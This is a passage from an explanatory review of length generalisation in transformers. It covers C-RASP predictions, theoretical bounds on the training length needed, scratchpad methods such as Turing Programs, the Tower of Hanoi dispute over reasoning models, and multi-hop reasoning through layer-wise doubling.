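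| Two bracket types, limited depth | E | E | E | E | E | E | – | No |
| Two bracket types, any depth | H | H | E | H | E | H | – | No |
| One-hop induction | E | E | E | H | E | E | – | Yes |
| Two-hop induction | E | E | E | H | E | E | – | No |
| Three-hop induction | E | E | E | H | E | E | – | No |
| Is this edge in the graph? | H | E | E | H | E | E | – | No |
| Is there a directed path? | H | H | H | H | H | H | – | No |
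| Is there an undirected path? | H | H | H | H | H | H | – | No |
| Correct predictions | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 5 of 6 | |

C-RASP made the most correct predictions, 13 out of 16, but always predicting failure would have scored 10, because models failed on 10 of the tasks. One of C-RASP's correct predictions depends on a single model, the only one of 135 to extrapolate on the task with one bracket type and any nesting depth. If that model had failed, C-RASP would have scored 12 and always predicting failure would have scored 11.

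Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that a task is easy. A theorist can show that a task is easy by choosing suitable weights by hand, but training may never find those weights.

### One-hop induction

One-hop induction is hard by the C-RASP criterion, yet 5 of the 27 configurations extrapolated on it. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that C-RASP can count tokens but can't select one by comparing a query with keys. They prove that this makes a large difference when a model must look up one of many stored values. With about a million keys, a single attention head can do the lookup with vectors of 22 numbers, while a C-RASP program needs at least 52,000 counts.

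*A Formal Framework* uses a slightly different induction task, which does have a C-RASP program if the program can use local position information. The model gives each symbol a probability proportional to how often it has followed the current one. In "abababaca", b has followed a three times and c once, so b gets 75%. In Altabaa and colleagues' version, the model must instead predict whatever followed the most recent earlier a, which is c. A program can get the frequencies from counts, but counts don't show which earlier a came last.

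The test strings also make this mismatch weaker evidence against C-RASP. They are random, with no symbol twice in a row, so the most recent earlier occurrence is four tokens back on average, and more than 32 tokens back in about 4 strings per million. A model that ignored everything more than 32 tokens back would score almost perfectly at any length, and so would a C-RASP program that could check nearby positions. The proof that C-RASP can't solve the task covers all strings, including those with long gaps, which the test almost never contained.

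### Parity and learning

C-RASP correctly predicts that models fail on parity, but its explanation is a limit on programs that must work at every length, which can't explain why models also fail when trained only on 8-bit strings. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer models on such strings. With 65,536 training examples, the models got only 49.7 to 59.1% of the training examples right. There are only 256 different 8-bit strings, and each appeared about 2,000 times during training, so a model could have memorised the answers.

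Sensitivity fits this result better because it concerns which solutions training can find. But the runs lasted only 2,048 steps, so longer training might succeed. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn parity, because a first layer that mostly ignores positions would average all the bits.

Models also failed to learn the graph task of checking for an edge, even at the sizes they trained on. Altabaa and colleagues then placed the question before the list of edges and labelled each edge as a match or not. With these changes, models learned the task at nearly every size, and one configuration extrapolated to 256. Here too, C-RASP correctly predicted that the task would be hard but didn't explain why models failed.

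### Brackets with limited depth

According to all six theories that apply, brackets with limited depth should be easy. Altabaa and colleagues wrote a C-RASP program for the task. It computes the depth of every bracket and checks that, at each depth, closing brackets of a type never outnumber opening ones of that type. With a depth limit of four, models solved the task at every size up to 256 when they trained on that size, but no model trained on sizes up to 32 extrapolated to 256.

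A depth limit makes extrapolation harder, possibly because equal attention computes fractions instead of counts. With one bracket type and no limit, the model only has to check whether more brackets have opened than closed, so it compares the difference with zero at every length. With a limit of four, it must also detect a difference of exactly four, which is 6.3% of the 64 brackets in the longest training input but only 0.8% of the 512 in the longest test input. The model would have to learn a threshold that changes with length.

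### Encodings and large models

Different tasks needed different positional encodings to extrapolate. Only NoPE with a start token extrapolated on brackets of a single type nested to any depth, which is consistent with the theorem for programs that use no position information. Relative encodings worked on one-hop induction. Sinusoidal positions worked for reporting the symbol at a given place among the first 20. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding a task needs.

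The results for small models also don't carry over directly to large language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of these, including GPT-5, on written versions of the tasks with reasoning turned off. The models reliably solved only two at size 128: checking whether all bits are 1 and checking whether a graph contains an edge. They failed on majority, which small models had learned and extrapolated on. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, it solved most of the tasks at that size, though not brackets or binary addition.

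## How long must the training examples be?

The theorem about C-RASP, the language of counting programs, guarantees extrapolation once the training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. The required length depends on how long inputs can get before two different rules give different outputs.

### Length complexity

Consider two rules for accepting strings of a's and b's:

- The string contains at least one a.
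- The string contains at least one a but fewer than 1,000.

The two rules agree on every string of up to 999 symbols, so a learner could study all of these strings, more than $10^{300}$ of them, without finding out which rule is right. At 1,000 symbols, the rules disagree only on the string made entirely of a's. They disagree on about half of random strings of 2,000 symbols.

Both rules are short C-RASP programs, because the number 1,000 takes only 10 binary digits. A threshold of a million takes 20, so doubling the number of digits makes the necessary strings a thousand times longer.

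Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, give this length a name. The length complexity of a set of rules is the smallest length by which every two different rules in the set have disagreed at least once. For the set $F_c$ of all rules with complexity at most $c$, it is

$$N(c) = \min\{\, n : \text{for all } f \ne g \text{ in } F_c,\ f(x) \ne g(x) \text{ for some } x \text{ with } |x| \le n \,\}$$

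Complexity can mean, for example, the length of the program or the largest number in it. An idealised learner always finds the right rule if it tries rules from simplest to most complex and picks the first one that fits every string of up to $N(c)$ symbols. No learner can guarantee this with only shorter strings, because two different rules would then fit the same data and either could be right.

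$N(c)$ is finite because only finitely many rules have complexity at most $c$, but it may be impossible to calculate. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound on $N(c)$ exists exactly when some procedure can decide whether any two programs compute the same rule. If there is such a bound, the procedure can compare the two programs on every string up to that length.

The length needed also depends on which rules the learner considers. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For automata with up to $c$ states, strings of up to $2c-2$ symbols are enough to identify the rule. Parity takes two states, so an ideal learner that considered only automata with up to two states could identify it from the seven strings of zero, one or two bits. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as program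 code, there is no computable bound on the length needed.

### Shallow counting programs

The simplest programs that Chen and colleagues study have one layer. They compare the number of 1s in a string of $n$ bits with a fixed proportion of its length:

$$a \cdot (\text{number of 1s}) - b\,n > d$$

Majority is the case $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0$. If no constant exceeds $T$ in size, training strings of length proportional to $T^2$ are enough. Larger constants allow rules that are harder to tell apart. For example, "more than 98/99 of the bits are 1s" and "more than 99/100 of the bits are 1s" first disagree at 100 bits, on strings with exactly one 0.

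Chen and colleagues also cover a restricted kind of two-layer program. Its first layer has $K$ heads, each of which checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some threshold. The second layer counts the positions that pass each check and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a proportion of the length. A one-head example is "The 1s have been in the majority at more than half of the positions." For these programs, the sufficient length is $T^{O(K)}$, which grows exponentially with the number of heads. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of them need strings of about $T^K$ symbols, but they have no proof.

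### Simulating long inputs with short ones

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, work with idealised transformers instead of programs. Let $f$ be the target and $g$ the model that training produced. For any long input $x$, they construct a short input $z$ on which both transformers behave almost as they do on $x$. The difference between them on $x$ then can't be much larger than their difference on $z$:

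$$\|f(x)-g(x)\| \le \|f(x)-f(z)\| + \|f(z)-g(z)\| + \|g(z)-g(x)\|$$

Transformers begin to extrapolate once the training data include inputs long enough to simulate all longer ones. For example, a head that attends equally to all tokens outputs their average, so a short input with the same proportion of each token produces the same output as a long one.

For one-layer transformers with limited numerical precision, the sufficient training length is of the order of the larger of two terms:

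$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big(\frac{\tau L}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2}\, |\Sigma|^{6}\, \Delta^{7}$$

In the second term, $L$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the number of positions after which the position vectors repeat, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, $\tau$ is the distance over which the model uses relative position, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Halving the acceptable error quadruples this term, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64.

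The first term is the length beyond which attention ignores every token that doesn't have the top score. The scores in these transformers grow with the logarithm of length, so the weight of lower-scoring tokens eventually rounds to zero. With a precision of $p = 16$ bits and a smallest gap of $\gamma = 1$ between different scores, this is guaranteed to happen by 65,536 tokens. With a gap of 0.5, it is guaranteed only by 4.3 billion tokens. Izzo and colleagues point out that attention can reach this state at much shorter lengths, and a trained model in one of their experiments nearly did.

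For two-layer transformers, they assume unlimited precision and get a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. They also prove a version for average rather than worst-case error, which requires short and long inputs to have similar statistics. Some such condition is necessary, because training on short texts could never be enough if one set of tokens appeared only in short texts and another only in long ones.

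The experiments used three artificial tasks. One-layer models had to compute a wavy function of the balance between two symbols, or average the bits at every $p$-th position. Two-layer models had to predict the next token from what had followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens. On each task, the loss levelled off as the test inputs grew longer. The plateau was lower after training on longer inputs, and higher when the function was wavier or when $p$, $k$ or the vocabulary was larger. These trends match the theory, though the experiments don't test the exponents.

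### No computable bound for two layers

Chen and colleagues' two-layer result covers only some programs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for two-layer C-RASP programs in general. The proof turns polynomial equations into programs. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists.

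The first step is to break an equation into small parts. For example, $xy + 3 = w$ becomes $u = x \cdot y$, $v = 3$ and $u + v = w$. A string then represents a possible solution, where the number of x's is the value of $x$, and likewise for the other variables. To check $v = 3$ or $u + v = w$, a program only has to compare counts.

Multiplication needs a special pattern. To represent $3 \times 2 = 6$, the string is

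xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters are extra symbols that only help with checking. The program checks that y and Y alternate and that every block of z's or Z's is in its proper place. It also checks two running totals:

- At every y, there have been more z's than Z's so far, and the difference equals the number of x's.
- At every Y, there have been equally many z's and Z's.

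Together, these checks force every block of z's to be as long as the block of x's, so the number of z's is the product. The first layer computes the running counts and the second counts the positions that fail a check, as in the program for balanced brackets.

The last step joins the parts with a separator and checks that each variable has the same count wherever it appears. The finished program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. If a computable length bound existed, one could run the program on every string up to that bound. If it rejected them all, it would be equivalent to the program that rejects everything, and the equation would have no solution. This procedure would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable, so no such bound exists. The length complexity of two-layer C-RASP therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size.

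This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues can't compare a difference between counts with a constant, as in "at most four more a's than b's". Izzo and colleagues require feed-forward networks whose output changes gradually, while every known way of turning C-RASP programs into transformers uses an operation whose output jumps suddenly. Yang and colleagues suggest that testing whether two counts are equal requires such a jump.

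### Fixed precision

Real computers round numbers to a fixed number of bits. If a transformer also rounds its attention weights this way, it can count only up to some limit. It therefore can't compute majority at every length, because that requires comparing two counts that grow without limit. However, its length complexity has a computable bound, which is exponential in the transformer's precision, width and depth.

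Yang and colleagues also prove that no bound of a lower order is possible. A one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can check whether a string has at least $2^p$ a's. The shortest string it accepts has 1,024 symbols with 10 bits of precision and over a million with 20 bits.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training set needs only strings with a short compressed description, such as "a thousand a's, then a b". This set is still exponential in program size, but it is much smaller than a set of every string up to an exponential length.

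Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain why trained transformers fail to extrapolate on parity even when the number of a's is limited. If a string can have at most 100 a's, a C-RASP program can check for an even number of them by listing all 51 possibilities (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100), so the theory predicts extrapolation. Transformers do extrapolate when they only have to check whether there are more than a certain number of a's, which takes a very short program. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure on parity to the program's length, since their bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the maximum number of a's in the parity task but only polynomially with the threshold in the counting task.

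The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but training might need far fewer. Altabaa and colleagues' models also failed to fit parity on 8-bit strings, so a lack of long examples can't be the only obstacle.

### A few long strings or many short ones

Developers usually have a limited number of training tokens, which they can divide into many short examples or fewer long ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) works out this trade-off for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

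Take the two rules from the start of this section, but with a threshold of 20 a's instead of 1,000. Only strings with at least 20 a's separate them. For random strings of a's and b's, the cost of finding one is:

| String length | Share of strings with at least 20 a's | Average tokens per such string |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 21 million |
| 30 | 4.9% | 608 |
| 40 | 56% | 71 |
| 50 | 94% | 53 |
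| 80 | Nearly 100% | 80 |

Ten extra symbols cut the cost by a factor of more than 30,000, but beyond about 50 symbols extra length is a waste.

The general result has the same form. As two fixed-precision transformers read a string, their combined state can change only a limited number of times, at most $C$, and it never returns to an earlier state. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, each random symbol has a chance of at least $1/s$ of causing the next change, until no more are possible. If training uses $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

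$$\frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K, \tfrac1s) \ge C\big]$$

Here $B$ depends mainly on the size of the networks, and $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries, as in the table's second column. There is no guarantee for strings shorter than $C$ symbols. For strings of exactly $C$ symbols, the bound requires about $s^C$ times as many examples as it does for very long strings. For a fixed number of training tokens, the best string length is around $sC$.

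Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary gradient-based training. In the language A15, the model has to report whether all 15 symbols of an alphabet have appeared. Only about three in a million random 15-symbol strings contain all of them, compared with about 60% of 50-symbol strings. The researchers varied the number and length of the training strings, used ten seeds for each combination, and tested the models on strings five times as long as those in training. For the same number of training tokens, a few long strings gave higher accuracy than many short ones.

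The pattern was similar for two other tasks, detecting at least six alternating blocks of a's and b's and reporting which symbols have already followed the current one. More complex targets needed longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered little, although the bounds grow with it. Henry and colleagues kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the results don't cover cases where training fails. The theory also doesn't give a usable string length for a given task, because its constants are far too large at ordinary precision.

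### What the worst cases mean for ordinary training

A worst-case bound covers every rule of a given size, including programs that encode unsolvable equations, so ordinary tasks can be much easier. Majority, for example, is also a C-RASP program, but its constants are tiny, and small transformers trained on short strings extrapolate to longer ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that gradient descent must do worse than their ideal learner, which has every string up to some length and fits them all perfectly. This is true of a guarantee for every rule in the class, but not necessarily of a single task. A learner that chooses a rule without a threshold whenever one fits the data would learn "at least one a" from very short strings, but would learn the version with a limit of 1,000 only from data that no rule without a threshold fits. Gradient descent may have similar biases that happen to suit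 a task.

The upper bounds don't apply to gradient descent either. They assume a learner that searches all rules for the simplest one that fits the data, which is impractical for most classes of rules. Gradient descent may find a different rule, even when that learner would have enough data to find the correct one.

The theory also requires the right answer at every length, which most uses don't. A model that has mistakenly learned the limit of 1,000 a's is still correct on all 500-symbol inputs. In experiments, transformers often extrapolate from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, and then get worse. Yang and colleagues offer their bounds as one reason, but unseen positions and diluted attention could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define partial extrapolation in their framework.

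Longer examples help most when the cases that expose a model's error are very rare in short ones. If a model adds numbers by checking only three columns for a carry, random 100-digit sums expose the error about 11 times as often as ten-digit ones. They also use about ten times as many tokens, so there is little gain per token. Choosing sums with long carry chains, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes these cases common without making the sums longer.

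## Do written intermediate steps help with longer problems?

A transformer that answers immediately passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however many steps the problem needs. With a scratchpad, or chain of thought, the model can do more computation because it writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each token it writes starts another pass through all the layers. This can let it make many easy predictions instead of one hard one. But every step also lengthens the text, which brings back the problems of unseen distances and diluted attention.

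### How steps make a task easier

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* shows the benefit on a graph puzzle. The input lists the links between $2n$ points, which form either one ring or two rings of equal size, and the task is to determine whether two marked points are in the same ring. Any $n-1$ of the links look the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least $n$ links to do better than guessing. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7.

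With a scratchpad, the model follows the links from one marked point and writes down each point it reaches. The answer is yes if it reaches the other marked point and no if it returns to the start. Each step only requires finding the link that leaves the current point, and transformers learned this version easily. But the training data have to include the steps. Under some technical assumptions, the paper proves that a transformer trained from scratch can't learn a variant of the puzzle if it has to discover useful steps from the final answer alone.

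Parity, which is hard in a single pass, becomes easier in the same way. The model goes through the bits and records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 11011, the steps can be bare, or they can also copy the position of the bit, counting down to 1:

| Bit | Bare step | Step with position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 5 odd |
| 1 | even | 4 even |
| 0 | even | 3 even |
| 1 | odd | 2 odd |
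| 1 | even | 1 even |

Either way, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, but with bare steps the model has to find that bit by its distance. If a single separator follows an $n$-bit input, the bit is always $n$ tokens before the last token written. Training on strings of up to 20 bits therefore covers distances up to 20, while a 40-bit string requires a distance of 40 at every step.

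If the input has the same position labels (5:1 4:1 3:0 2:1 1:1), they work like index hints in addition. The model can write "3" and read the bit next to the earlier 3, however far back it is. The last label is always 1, which marks where to stop. However, a 40-bit string starts with the label 40, which never occurs in shorter strings.

### Early results with large models

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested these ideas on LaMDA, a family of Google language models. They first fine-tuned four models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to give the parity of a bit string directly. The training strings had up to about 20 bits, and the test strings had up to 40. All four models failed on the longer strings, and size made little difference. The same happened when the models had to give the final value of a variable in a short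 computer program, with programs of 3 to 8 lines in training and up to 19 in testing.

In another experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and trained a model on strings with 10 to 20 ones. It was perfect on those counts and no better than guessing on others. The model had apparently learned to count the ones and give a memorised answer for each count, which doesn't work for counts it hasn't seen.

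Fine-tuning on scratchpads with bare steps also failed. When the input was longer than in training, even the early steps were often wrong, as one would expect if the model was reading the wrong bits. Anil and colleagues then added padding so that the right bit was always equally far away and the total length never changed. This helped, but the models still extrapolated poorly, which the researchers attributed mostly to distractors, the other bits in the input.

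Scratchpads worked better when Anil and colleagues showed them in the prompt instead of training on them. The researchers rewrote the parity task as a story about coin flips, with numbered steps such as "(4) After Williams flips, coin turns to tails". Given a few short worked examples, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters followed the pattern for up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. Fine-tuning the model on such problems without examples in the prompt made it more accurate on short problems but less accurate on the longest ones. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt improved accuracy at all lengths. Larger models benefited more from scratchpad prompts, although size had not helped with fine-tuning.

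These benefits did not carry over to every task. On the computer programs, fine-tuned models extrapolated about equally well with and without examples in the prompt. The model also did poorly after fine-tuning on parity in an unfamiliar format, a task it couldn't previously do from examples alone. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning harms extrapolation when it has to teach a new skill, but leave a proper test to later work.

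### Making every step look alike

A model that learns the right steps may also learn a fixed number of steps to take. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* tested this on the ring puzzle. Every input had 24 points, but reaching the answer took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test, so only the depth changed. The model was perfect on the training problems but failed on the deeper ones.

The paper's remedy is an inductive scratchpad. When the model writes a new step, a mask lets it attend only to the question and the latest step. The scratchpad also renumbers the positions as if that step came straight after the question. Step 12 then looks like step 2, so the number of steps no longer matters. With this change, the model could solve the 12-step puzzles after training on 6-step ones.

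Even with written intermediate steps, the question itself gets longer in tasks like parity and addition. One method for parity puts random spaces between the bits, so that short training strings also cover positions far along the input. Models trained this way on up to 30 bits worked on up to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. The same method extended addition from 10 digits to 18. Another version shifts the two numbers after each step, so that the next digits to add are always in the same place. It extended addition from 4 digits to 26 but required a less natural input format.

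Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, keep each step simple by making it an edited copy of the one before. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes one cell of a tape at a time according to fixed rules, and it can carry out any algorithm. A Turing Program writes out the tape again after each change. For 387 + 256, the steps are:

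| Text | What changed |
|---|---|
| 387+256 | |
| 38h+25g (1,3) | 7 + 6 = 13, so carry 1 and write 3 |
| 3i+2f (1,43) | 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, so carry 1 and write 4 |
| d+c (0,643) | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so carry 0 and write 6 |
| 643 | |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. Digits disappear once they are used, so the model mostly has to copy and never has to work out which column comes next.

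Hou and colleagues use Hard-ALiBi to make copying reliable. In a layer of 16 attention heads, six can attend to only the nearest one to six tokens, while the other ten can attend to everything and have no positional encoding. A model can copy with these heads by using the short-range ones to identify the last few symbols and the others to find the same sequence in the previous step.

Hou and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters from scratch, with these results:

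| Task | Trained up to | Tested at | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 examples | 80 examples | 95% |

Accuracy on longer sums still varied considerably across five seeds, though less than in the earlier experiments with index hints. Hou and colleagues also trained models to simulate random Turing machines, and these models extrapolated from 50 input tokens to over 100.

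Rewriting the tape makes the text grow with the square of the problem's size. By my count of the symbols above, a 50-digit sum takes about 4,000 tokens and a 100-digit sum takes over 15,000.

The model never has to attend to all the written steps, though. Hou and colleagues limit its attention to the latest 500 tokens, and one step of a 100-digit sum takes about 200, so the step it has to copy stays within that window.

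The method is general in that any algorithm can be written as a Turing Program, but someone has to know the algorithm and write out its steps for the training data. An algorithm that needs many steps also produces a very long text.

### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Deeper problems need longer scratchpads, so the benefit of writing steps may shrink with depth. Tong and colleagues tested this on their logic problems by fine-tuning two versions of each model, one that wrote a proof before judging whether a statement was true and one that judged it directly. The problems differed in depth and in breadth (the number of different statements of a given size).

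Models that wrote proofs usually extrapolated better on the two broad, fairly shallow sets of problems, but direct prediction did better on the two narrow sets. The gap there reached 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest set, which uses versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two). Models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often didn't finish the proof and so gave no verdict.

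Tong and colleagues analysed the trade-off in a simpler task. There are $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each, and a one-layer model must say whether one symbol leads to another. Training covers pairs up to a certain distance apart, and the test uses pairs further apart. The direct model answers at once, while the other first lists the symbols in the second symbol's chain. With $H$ as the length of the model's vectors, theory and experiment gave these rates:

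| | Direct answer | With listed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer distances as $B$ grows | Falls as $1/B^2$ | Stays level |
| Longest chains the model can learn | Proportional to $H$ | Proportional to $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Largest number of chains it can learn | Proportional to $H^2$ | Proportional to $H^2$ |

Making the vectors four times as long therefore allows chains four times as long for direct answers but only twice as long with listed steps. This is due to attention dilution, in which the trained model attends almost equally to every symbol in the list. The last two rows describe what a model can fit in training, not how far it extrapolates. The theory also assumes that the listed steps are correct.

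The logic experiments show that long proofs can hurt performance, but not that commercial reasoning models would do better without their reasoning. The models in the experiments learned from fixed formal proofs, whereas current reasoning models develop their own steps through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Yes-or-no questions also let a model that answers directly succeed through a shortcut, which is probably easier to find when all the statements have a similar form.

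### The dispute over growing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

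Reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did better than ordinary language models on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

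Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests measured the wrong thing. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to write out solutions for only 12 or 13 disks. Several models nearly always succeeded when Lawsen instead asked them to write a program that solves 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials. He acknowledged that the collapse came well before the token limit, and argued that the models were choosing to cut their answers short.

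That explanation doesn't fit the errors. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move was around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the collapse either, because DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks when it always picked the most probable token.

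A steep fall in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a failure to follow the algorithm. If each move is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p = 0.999$, the chance of an error-free solution is 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the reported results. A rate that typically causes a mistake by move 40 would also spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly. The error rate per move seems to have risen as the puzzle grew, much as Anil and colleagues' models made mistakes in early steps when the input was too long.

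Lawsen was right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them and pointed out that most models already failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves.

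*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, each request asked for only a few moves from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. More moves did not make the puzzle harder when there were many ways to solve it.

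*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise treats solution length as one of three factors, along with the number of possible moves and how local the rules are. Familiarity may matter too. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but the puzzle sizes in the models' training data are unknown, as are the problem sizes in the training data of the commercial models tested on addition.

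By writing a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, a model shows that it can state a rule that works for any number of disks, and in practice it could run the program. Carrying out the rule step by step is a different ability, and the models tested in 2025 failed at it well before they ran out of space.

### Puzzle results in 2026

Newer models still showed sharp drops in accuracy in the first half of 2026. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain size, which varied by puzzle, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take abrupt collapse as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, but by the formula above, accuracy can also collapse abruptly when a model follows the right algorithm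 with a small error rate.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on five puzzles of each kind at each of four difficulty levels. In Tents, a logic puzzle on a grid, GPT-5 solved all 15 puzzles at the three easier levels and none at the hardest. In Mosaic, it solved 14 of 15 at the easier levels and none at the hardest, while its average output fell from about 22,000 tokens to 9,000. Shojaee and colleagues had reported the same drop in effort in earlier models.

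Scores rose quickly during the year. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles they received from each benchmark. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 puzzles from each of three sets:

| Puzzle set | Solved | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Snowflake puzzles | 100% | 3,797 tokens |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 54% | 50,794 tokens |
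| Maze-Hard | 26% | 14,319 tokens |

Output limits still mattered on Sudoku-Extreme, where 14 of Claude's 23 failures came from reaching the maximum number of tokens, so its score might have been higher with a higher limit. These benchmarks are sets of hard puzzles rather than one puzzle at increasing sizes, so the scores don't show how many disks a model from late 2026 could handle in the Tower of Hanoi.

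## Can a model reason through more steps than it was trained on?

A model that answers without writing intermediate steps has to do all its reasoning inside its layers. Each layer updates every token's vector at the same time, using only the vectors from the layer before. A lookup that needs the result of another lookup therefore has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take.

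### Sixteen hops in four rounds

Suppose person 0 reports to person 1, person 1 reports to person 2, and so on up a long chain. A model reads these facts in shuffled order and must find who is 16 levels above person 0. If each layer follows one link, the model finds person 1, then person 2, and so on, reaching person 16 after 16 layers.

A faster method doubles the distance in each round. At the start, each person's vector contains the number of that person's boss. In every round, each vector attends to the person it currently names and copies the number stored there. If $b_r(x)$ is the number in person $x$'s vector after $r$ rounds, then

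$$b_{r+1}(x) = b_r(b_r(x))$$

| | Person 0's vector names | Person 8's vector names |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 9 |
| Round 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Round 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Round 4 | 16 | 24 |

In round 4, person 0's vector can jump from 8 to 16 because person 8's vector already contains 16, even though the question never mentions person 8. A thousand hops would take only ten rounds.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can use this method on the induction task described earlier. Their construction needs $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers for $k$ hops, so 16 hops take six layers, two for the first hop and four for the doublings. They also prove that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of $k$ unless the model is very wide. This second proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture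 that parallel computers need about $\log n$ rounds to tell one ring of $n$ points from two rings of $n/2$ points.

Trained models matched the construction. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of problems with up to 16 hops. They did not test more hops than the models were trained on. Six layers were enough for 16 hops, five for 8 and four for 4, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. Altabaa and colleagues' small models, by contrast, failed to extrapolate to longer inputs even when the problems had only two or three hops.

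Doubling needs a vector for every entity along the chain, so it may not work when the facts are stored in the model's weights and the input names only the starting entity and the relations. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts about 500 people with 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", then tested them on new questions with the same number of hops as in training. The models identified each intermediate person in a deeper layer than the one before, and the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops.

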